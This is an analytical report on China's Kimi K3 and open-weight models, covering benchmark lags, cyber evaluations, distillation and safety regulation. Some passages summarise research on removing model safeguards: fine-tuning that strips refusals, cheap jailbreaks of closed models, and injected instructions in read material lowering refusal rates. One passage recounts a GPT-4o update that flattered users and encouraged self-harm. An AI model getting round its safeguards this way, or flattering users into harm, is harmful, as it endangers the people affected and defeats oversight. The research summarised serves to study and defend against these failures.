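When Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, the company's product site, Kimi, said the model could work with images and take in a million tokens of text at once. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. It also reports that K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's broader text ranking and cost 40% less. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* (2026) reports that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, ranked K3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

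Axios declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up at the frontier and that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that it lagged by six to eight months. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". OpenAI would lose much of its business in such a world, so the remark is weak evidence of the danger, but it shows that someone at OpenAI took the competition seriously.

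Moonshot's Chinese competitors suffered some of the quickest losses. TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* ("After Kimi K3's release, Nvidia is not the one panicking most", 2026) reports that shares in Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, fell 28% on the day of the launch and almost 20% on the next trading day. Shares in MiniMax, another developer, fell nearly 16% on the first day. TMTPost attributes the fall to investors realising that a model company's lead may be shorter than they had assumed. By the same reasoning, Moonshot's own lead may also be shorter than investors assume.

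A week after the launch, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published less flattering results on how well K3 could attack computers. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, models had to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable American models ran code of their own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

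The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once somebody gives it access, though the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

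The institutes turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The difference in the abilities available to an attacker was therefore probably smaller than the difference in scores.

In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz also places K3 behind the frontier, by at least four months and more likely six, though he calls it a very good model. He points out that all of its published scores came from its most thorough setting, in which it typically uses far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests. He expects it to do less well in practical work than on benchmarks. A lower price per token also saves customers less if the model needs more tokens to do the same job.

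AISI's figures for cost per task avoid this problem, although they cover earlier models. On cyber tasks that both models being compared could solve every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices.

### Measuring the distance in months

Researchers usually measure the distance to the frontier as a release lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. The lag depends on which tests they use, which closed models they count and which end date they choose.

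*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale of general ability. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from the public release of the first closed model with at least the same score to the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months.

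The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier, so Ergo was about six months behind. The best Chinese open-weight model is thus about three months ahead of the best American one.

By the same method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, which is hard to reconcile with claims of a gap of a couple of weeks. Part of the difference comes from the choice of index. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. On that index, the only models ahead of K3 at its launch were GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which was then five weeks old. Raschka chose a different index because its scores remain comparable over time. The choice of index mattered again in October, when Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3.1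 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. On Epoch AI's general index, Astra shared first place that month.

A lag measured in months also fails to show how large the difference in ability is. On 3 December the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points ahead of K3.1 Pro, which was only 14 points ahead of Ergo. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about K3, which he thinks was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

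AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, gives the fullest public account of how the gap in cybersecurity is measured. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might solve to some that need an expert, and gave each model five attempts. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open-weight models it had tested through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so they may be slightly better than they appear.

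Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity looks worse for open-weight models, putting them six to seven months behind the best closed models. The comparison, summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), combines results from several tests into one score. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scores 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some scores rest on only a few tests.

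Much of the disagreement between Epoch AI and AISI comes from counting from different dates. Epoch AI counts back from October, when it made the comparison, while AISI counts back from the open-weight model's release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, about four to five months after the release of the two OpenAI models on either side of it in the comparison. By AISI's method, that lag would fall within or just below the institute's range.

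CAISI has also measured general ability, and it found longer lags than Raschka did. In April it found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It later judged GLM-5.2 to be about level overall with GPT-5.2, a model six months older, but put GLM-5.2's lag in cybersecurity at only four months. Epoch AI, using its general index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

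| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dig.watch, on CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | Leading American models of about eight months earlier | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months at release |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.5 | 4 to 7 months at release |
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | General | Frontier closed models | 4 months on average |
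| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months in October |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days on 3 December |

The choice of tests may explain some of the remaining spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can deliberately train models for a public test, or its questions can end up in the training data by accident. This can happen with closed models too, but the larger gap on private tests suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open models more than those of closed ones.

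A test of practical work gave a similar result. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined jobs like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. With so few tasks, the result is more useful as a warning about benchmarks than as an estimate of the gap.

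Most of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Raschka's timeline includes only closed models that the public can use, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. If a company had a model for two months before releasing it, an open-weight model measured as three months behind would really be five months behind that company.

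This correction applies fully to the gap between open-weight models and the frontier, but less to the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies also have unreleased models. Moonshot sold K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing its weights, so by Raschka's index the model was 52 days behind at launch rather than 64. Outsiders do not know how much stronger the best unreleased models are in either country.

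### How much distillation explains

The gap may be small because Chinese developers have learned from American models. Axios reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese companies of using millions of exchanges with advanced American models as training data in "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. American officials have made similar accusations. If the accusations are true, part of the Chinese companies' progress depends on continued access to the models they are trying to catch up with.

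Records of millions of exchanges could show that a company had collected answers on a large scale, but neither the records nor the published weights can establish how much of K3's ability came from those answers. That would require training a similar model without the answers and comparing the two, which only a company with Moonshot's data and a great deal of compute could do.

Outsiders therefore have to look for signs in how the model behaves. Mowshowitz considers K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks it is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. Distillation would likely produce this pattern, since a stronger model's answers are most useful for teaching a pretrained model how to carry out tasks. But a company that was good at post-training and short of chips for pretraining would produce the same pattern.

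The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did so poorly at building exploits. A student model can only imitate its teacher's answers, and American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so a model distilled from theirs may have few good examples to learn from.

GLM-5.3 is hard to explain if most Chinese progress comes from copying. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On the exploit test that K3 had failed, only those two scored higher among the models Z.ai tested. Z.ai ran these tests itself, but others have since confirmed that the model is strong. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI had it build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.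 If American safeguards kept most examples of such work out of reach, Z.ai must have taught the model much of this skill another way.

Moonshot would also have had little time to copy from Fable 5, the best American model. Because of the export-control order in June, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared, so any large-scale distillation for K3 probably relied mostly on older models.

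Smuggled chips, like distillation, are a disputed source of Chinese progress. Axios reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through large smuggling networks. Distillation saves only part of the work, because a company must still design a model with trillions of parameters and find the compute to pretrain it. Distillation probably helped some Chinese developers, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from those of smuggled chips and good engineering.

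A crackdown on distillation might provide a partial test. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls and action against distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Raschka's figures showed no sign of this by early December, since K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release than K3 had been. Even if the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was losing answers from American models or losing American chips. This matters for proposals to sanction companies that distil, because sanctions would do little to slow progress that has other causes.

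### Whether the strongest Chinese models will stay open

Fedasiuk wrote in July that China had caught up. In October, his *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) argued that the country's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The two positions are consistent, because China gave up little by publishing models that were well behind, but a government may want to keep a model near the frontier from its rivals. The American Enterprise Institute lists Fedasiuk as the paper's author, although the page's details also credit Alexander Rosenquist.

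There were signs of this before K3 appeared. Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Mythos had added to the pressure. A limit on foreign access would in practice rule out publishing the weights, since published weights can't be kept within China.

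In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, however, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise to keep releasing models, but Webster thinks they read too much into one line. The phrase comes from a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed, and Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

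Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would be enough to make Beijing restrict open models, because a person who used one to plan a revolt would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms that verify users' identities and monitor what they write. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. He noted in August that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, and evidently had not thought them too dangerous. British and American tests at the time put the best Chinese models well behind the frontier in offensive cyber ability.

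GLM-5.3 weakened that reassurance. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has long warned about open weights, so it had reasons to publicise the result. But attackers can use the model against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones, which is the danger Webster thought might change minds in Beijing.

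Z.ai was unusually cautious with the release. It first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. It published the weights under the MIT licence after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai had attended the meetings with officials earlier in the summer, but nothing public shows that the officials asked for the delay.

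In October the Chinese government surprised the industry with a proposal for new export controls on AI. Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist, argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply of models, but was not doing so. The threat alone might make foreign companies more careful about relying on the next Chinese release, though export controls could not take away the copies they already have.

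So far the releases have continued. Moonshot published K3's weights after the July meetings, and on 4 November, after the export proposal, it published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model to date. The releases in 2026 therefore support Thorbecke's reading better than a prediction of imminent closure. They do not contradict Fedasiuk's claim, which concerns more powerful models. Every model that Beijing has allowed to be released was still some months behind the best American ones.

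Chinese developers could also decide to close their models without government pressure. The commercial case for open weights is strongest for a company with too few chips, little reputation abroad and a model that customers would not pay a premium for. If Moonshot had enough compute to serve everyone who wanted K3's successor, and that successor led the world, releasing the weights would cost the company far more in lost sales. It could give its own service a head start of several months, rather than 12 days, before releasing them, or publish only smaller models and keep the largest for paying customers.

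## Whether safety rules would fall harder on open models

As long as Chinese companies publish their strongest models, safety rules could cost them more than they cost American companies that keep theirs closed. This could happen even if the rules mention neither China nor open weights. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some safety rules cost more to meet, or become impossible to meet, once a model's weights are public.
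2. Chinese developers depend on publishing weights, while the leading American developers mostly sell access to closed models.
3. Rules that apply equally to everyone would therefore burden Chinese developers most.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a related complaint from critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that rules meant to improve safety could make it harder for competitors to release models. The conclusion also depends on whether the rules would reach Chinese developers. If Moonshot AI can ignore a Californian law, the law doesn't burden Moonshot, though a differently written one might burden the American companies that host its models. Even a real difference in burden may be justified if publishing a dangerous model creates more risk than selling access to it.

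### Seven rules compared

| Rule | Developer of a closed model | Developer of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Tests the model with its filters and account checks in place | Must also test what outsiders could turn the model into |
| Durable safeguards | Can put filters around the model and repair them later | Needs safeguards that survive changes to the weights |
| Monitoring for misuse | Sees the requests that reach its service | Sees requests to its own service but not to other copies |
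| Withdrawal of a dangerous model | Can switch the model off for everyone | Can stop distributing the model but cannot recall copies |
| Incident reporting | Can detect many incidents itself | Often has to learn of incidents from others |
| Embedded evaluators | Gives them access to staff, models and training | Gives them the same access |
| Caps on development speed | Slows down on reaching the cap | Slows down on reaching the cap |

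Testing costs an open-weight developer more because it has to make and test modified versions of its model as well as the one it publishes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out guidelines from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. It explains that a company that sells access can test its model together with the filters and account checks around it, while a company that publishes weights has to estimate the most that a well-funded outsider could get out of them.

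Few companies test how dangerous their open-weight models become when deliberately retrained for harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the retrained versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Such tests are therefore possible, but a mistake has worse consequences with an open-weight model because the developer cannot repair copies that people already have.

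Testing could cost less for Chinese models because they trail the frontier. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. Models level with the frontier would get standardised tests, and those well below it would need only simplified ones. No Chinese open-weight model released in 2026 would clearly have needed the most intensive evaluation.

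No one can monitor every use of a model once its weights are public, but a narrower duty could work. Moonshot can watch for abuse on its own paid service, just as Anthropic can. Tse and colleagues suggest that this monitoring may also reveal how people misuse downloaded copies. They also propose that hosting companies check customers' identities and monitor use. This would work best for the largest models, since few people own the hardware to run a model like K3. Part of the burden would then shift from the Chinese developer to the hosting companies, including American ones.

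Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show why open-weight models are harder to withdraw. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. An open-weight developer could still obey a law that required it only to stop distributing a dangerous model, warn its hosts and publish a corrected version.

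Incident reporting is less of a problem for open-weight developers than it may seem. Incidents during training and testing, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, happen before anyone publishes weights, so open and closed developers can both detect and report them. After release, an open-weight developer sees little of what happens on other people's machines. If the law requires companies to report only what they know, the open-weight developer may even have fewer reports to file, but the government then learns about fewer incidents.

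Embedded evaluators would mostly do their work before release too. A Chinese company might well refuse to let an American organisation such as METR into its offices, but OpenAI would probably object just as strongly to evaluators from Beijing. The obstacle is the evaluators' nationality, and it would be the same whether or not the company publishes its weights.

Caps on development speed also apply to training. An agreed limit on capability would first stop the company closest to it, currently an American developer of closed models, while companies behind it could continue until they reached the same level. Such caps address the danger of people losing control of AI, and openness matters less to that danger. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Z.ai has an interest in that conclusion,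 but the July incident, which began inside a closed developer, is consistent with it.

The first premise is therefore true of some rules but not all. Openness makes compliance impossible only when a rule requires control over every copy of a model or safeguards that nobody can remove.

### How well safeguards survive modification

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but open-weight models don't always refuse them, even before anyone modifies the models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a new open model of that name, compares it with three Chinese models acting as agents. Of 194 directly harmful requests, GLM-5.2 fully refused 72%, Kimi K3 70% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 59%. When the harmful instructions were in material the model was reading, not in the user's request, the rates fell to 22.5% for GLM-5.2 and 15% for the other two, though this test had only 40 tasks. The comparison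 includes no closed models, so it cannot show whether open-weight models refuse less often than closed ones.

Modification weakens these refusals much further. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model helped. It counted only modifications that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth, since a badly degraded model is of little use to an attacker. Every model, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 for harmful answers after at least one of the modifications. Retraining on harmless material also weakened the safeguards, so a business could damage them by accident while adapting a model to its own work.

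Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and K3 has 2.8 trillion. In a smaller trial, however, a larger model was not better protected. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. An attacker's main obstacle may be the cost of retraining a model as large as K3. Tse and colleagues think this limits the risk at the frontier mainly to well-resourced groups, but they note that one such group could publish its modified version for everyone else to use.

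Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood the strongest modifications while keeping the model useful. One defence reduced the average score after malicious modification from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Another cut the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attack, so defences like these might stop someone with little skill or patience.

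Claims about new defences also need independent checking. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining, but in independent tests even the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps.

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data has worked better than defences added later, because the model never learns what it would otherwise have to refuse to share. According to Casper and colleagues, this method has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats in some studies, but one attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. In another study they describe, a model that knew little about such threats could still answer questions about them when someone supplied a relevant textbook or paper. They also say it is unclear how to remove knowledge that helps attackers break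 into computers without removing what defenders need.

Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic have tried to make dangerous knowledge removable instead. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate module to a model for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. When the model trains on a text about virology, the virology module always learns from it and the rest of the model learns less. The developer can later delete the module or keep it for customers it trusts.

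To measure how much knowledge this removed, they compared each model with an ordinary one:

compute ratio = (training the ordinary model needs to predict a subject's texts equally well) ÷ (the ordinary model's full training)

A ratio of 1 means the model has lost nothing, and 0 means it predicts the texts no better than an untrained model. In a trial on children's stories, the ratio averaged 0.95 for subjects the model was supposed to keep. For one subject whose module was missing, it was 0.61, slightly lower than the 0.65 of a model that had never seen stories on that subject. Both figures are well above 0, presumably because models learn much of the same language from stories about other subjects.

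Models with up to 5 billion parameters, trained on scientific papers and code, gave similar results, and deleting a module removed relatively more as the models grew. The missing knowledge was also harder to restore than knowledge researchers had tried to erase after training. But Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker only a little data, and they expect that someone with much more data or compute could recover part of the knowledge. K3 is 560 times the size of their largest model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used the method in any of its Claude models and that some dangerous skills may be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate.

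*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes something similar for models already built from many specialised parts, called experts. The developer moves dangerous knowledge into extra experts and leaves them out of the public version.

If either method worked at full scale, a Chinese developer could publish most of a model and sell the complete version to customers it had vetted. A rule requiring durable safeguards would then cost the developer some sales but would not prevent open release. The loss could still be large in cybersecurity, because in July Hugging Face's defenders needed some of the same knowledge that attackers want.

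Customers can sometimes remove the safeguards from closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that many closed developers let customers fine-tune a model through a paid service, and cites an experiment that broke the safeguards of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning for less than 20 cents. A closed developer can inspect the customer's training data, close the account or stop offering the service, although Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can disguise harmful data to pass inspection. A rule on durable safeguards should therefore cover fine-tuning services as well as published weights.

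### What a fixed cost does to a small company

The same rule can burden developers unequally because they differ in revenue, as well as in openness. If a law required every frontier developer to spend $10 million a year on testing, a company with $65 billion in revenue would spend about 0.015% of it, while a company with $200 million would spend 5%.

An exemption for companies with revenue of $500 million or less would change the result:

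| Hypothetical company | Annual revenue | Share spent with no exemption | Share spent with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| Just above the threshold | $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| Small | $200 million | 5% | 0% |

The heaviest burden now falls on companies that have only just passed the threshold. Small companies below it bear none of it, however dangerous their models are.

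The difference in this example comes from size alone. The cost would be negligible for Meta, which publishes weights, while a small American company with a closed model would pay the full 5%. Openness would add to the burden if testing modified versions cost more. With an extra $5 million in testing costs, the small company's share would rise to 7.5% if it published its weights. Equal rules could therefore hurt a Chinese start-up both because it is small and because it publishes its weights, but they would barely affect Alibaba's finances.

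### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All covered developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

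The law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. But it does not require models to pass a government test before release, or developers to monitor every copy or recall a published model. Large companies must describe how they secure "unreleased" weights, which leaves them free to publish the weights later. An open-weight developer can meet these requirements.

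New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act has no exemption for open weights. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can examine a company's safety procedures whether or not the company publishes weights. The audit is a fixed cost, but it falls on large companies.

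The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of freely licensed models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models above that threshold must report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity and evaluate their models, including by simulating attacks on them. Tse and colleagues confirm that these duties extend to openly licensed models.

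The European rules come closest to creating the problem critics describe. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but an open-weight developer cannot fully recall one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €200 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to 7.5% of it, compared with 3% for a very large company.

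People who significantly change a model's abilities or risks can also become responsible for it under European rules. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Removing safeguards normally takes far less, so many people who do it would fall below this threshold.

Thresholds based on compute can miss leading models too. Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's duties for individual models might not apply to those. Chinese developers, with less compute, are even more likely to stay below the line. A common estimate of pretraining compute is six operations for each parameter in use and each token of training text. For a hypothetical model that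 uses 50 billion of its parameters at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens,

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is just over the European threshold but about an eighth of California's. A chip shortage would therefore help a Chinese company avoid California's rule.

These laws may still be hard to enforce against a Chinese company above the thresholds. SB 53 does not exempt foreign developers, but California would struggle to collect a fine from one with no office or property in the United States. The law's duties apply to whoever trained the model, so they don't apply to an American company that only hosts K3. The AI Act explicitly covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU, and those whose models pose systemic risk must appoint a representative there. The Commission could make business in Europe harder for a company that ignored it, but could not remove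 the copies Europeans had already downloaded.

These laws give only limited support to the argument about unequal burdens. The American ones mostly require companies to disclose what they do, and their thresholds exempt many smaller developers. The argument applies more strongly to stricter rules that politicians and companies have proposed.

### Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban

Anthropic proposed one such rule at the height of the alarm over Kimi K3. The company had refused to sign the letter defending open-weight models, and critics accused it of trying to shield its closed models from competition. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called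 those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies without stopping criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The tests would take place before release and cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Amodei approved of industry proposals to exempt less capable models. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement.

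The software developer Xe Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, replied that "mandatory safety testing is functionally a ban". Iaso drafted the post in late July and published it in September with a note that circumstances had changed. Iaso read the proposal as letting officials review every model before release, and thought it would confine progress to large companies. Masnick (2026) made a similar charge in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, whose full headline says that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

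Iaso's example does not support such a broad claim. Iaso uses a local model based on a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen for summaries and other simple jobs, and the proposed exemption for less capable models would probably cover it. But Iaso is right that the statement leaves the most important details open: who would run the tests, what result would count as a failure, and what would happen to a model that failed.

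Whether the rule amounted to a ban would depend on the standard for passing. If a capable model had to keep its safeguards after modification, the results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that no current open-weight model could pass. If the developer had to show that modified versions remained below a dangerous level of ability, weaker models could pass, as gpt-oss did in OpenAI's own tests. Regulators could also judge a release by how much it would add to what attackers can already get. K3 might then pass even if it could do harm, because comparable models were already available.

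Even a lenient rule could eventually amount to a ban on the strongest open-weight models. If the danger threshold stayed fixed while models improved, more of them would cross it each year. A developer would then have to keep its best models closed, remove their dangerous abilities or find safeguards that last. Although the proposal doesn't ban open-weight models in general, it could effectively ban those that compete most directly with Anthropic's.

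Z.ai, a Chinese company that depends on open release, has accepted part of this reasoning. It agrees that treating open and closed models equally may not be enough to make them equally safe. The guidelines it wrote with Concordia AI recommend stricter limits on dangerous capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a published model reaches every kind of user at once and its developer cannot add protection later. They also recommend suspending a release if the model crosses one of several "red lines", such as those for cyberattacks and biological threats. The guidelines are voluntary, and Z.ai would apply them to itself, whereas Amodei wants a legal requirement.

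The British law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It says regulators should consider what a model can do and which controls they can enforce, rather than openness alone.

### Which companies would have to slow down first

The second premise, that Chinese developers depend on publishing weights, is only partly true. Moonshot also sells access to its models, and it could respond to burdensome rules by keeping the next one closed. It would lose some of the hosts and foreign users who make up for its shortage of chips, but it could stay in business.

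Safety rules on open models would also burden some American companies. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) reports that in October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, three days after releasing a closed frontier model. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) reports that many American start-ups build products on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, because they cannot afford Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. Lambert and Xu argue that regulating open models because of China would hurt these companies and push other countries towards Chinese models.

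Some opponents of a slowdown make the reverse of the unequal-burden argument. They fear that pacing would restrict American companies first and leave foreign ones unrestricted. Events so far support them. Anthropic's delays and OpenAI's pauses slowed only American models, while Moonshot kept publishing.

The US export-control order in June had a similar effect, taking two Anthropic models offline while Chinese models stayed available. According to DW, Anthropic said applying the same rule to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but a strict enough rule can stop a closed model completely because its developer can comply.

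Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign customers who came to see American AI as unreliable might turn to Chinese models, especially open ones, as a back-up. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese companies made the four most-used models that week on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But the order came on the Friday of that week, so it cannot explain most of the demand. Fortune attributed the models' popularity to their balance of price and performance.

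The two complaints concern different stages of a model's development and release. Limits on training restrict whoever is ahead, while demands for control after release restrict whoever publishes model weights. An agreement between the United States and China could include both, so that each side gave something up. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that Beijing could see American proposals for open-weight safety rules as a pretext for crippling China's AI industry if the United States had no open-weight models capable enough for the rules to cover. Hedlin wants Washington to pay American companies to develop safer open-weight models at the frontier, partly so that both governments would accept comparable limits.

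## Safety or self-interest: the evidence on the developers' motives

Critics believe that Anthropic wants safety rules because they would hinder its competitors. A rule can help a company's business even if the company supports it for other reasons, so this accusation needs evidence about motives as well as effects.

### How a company can profit from regulation

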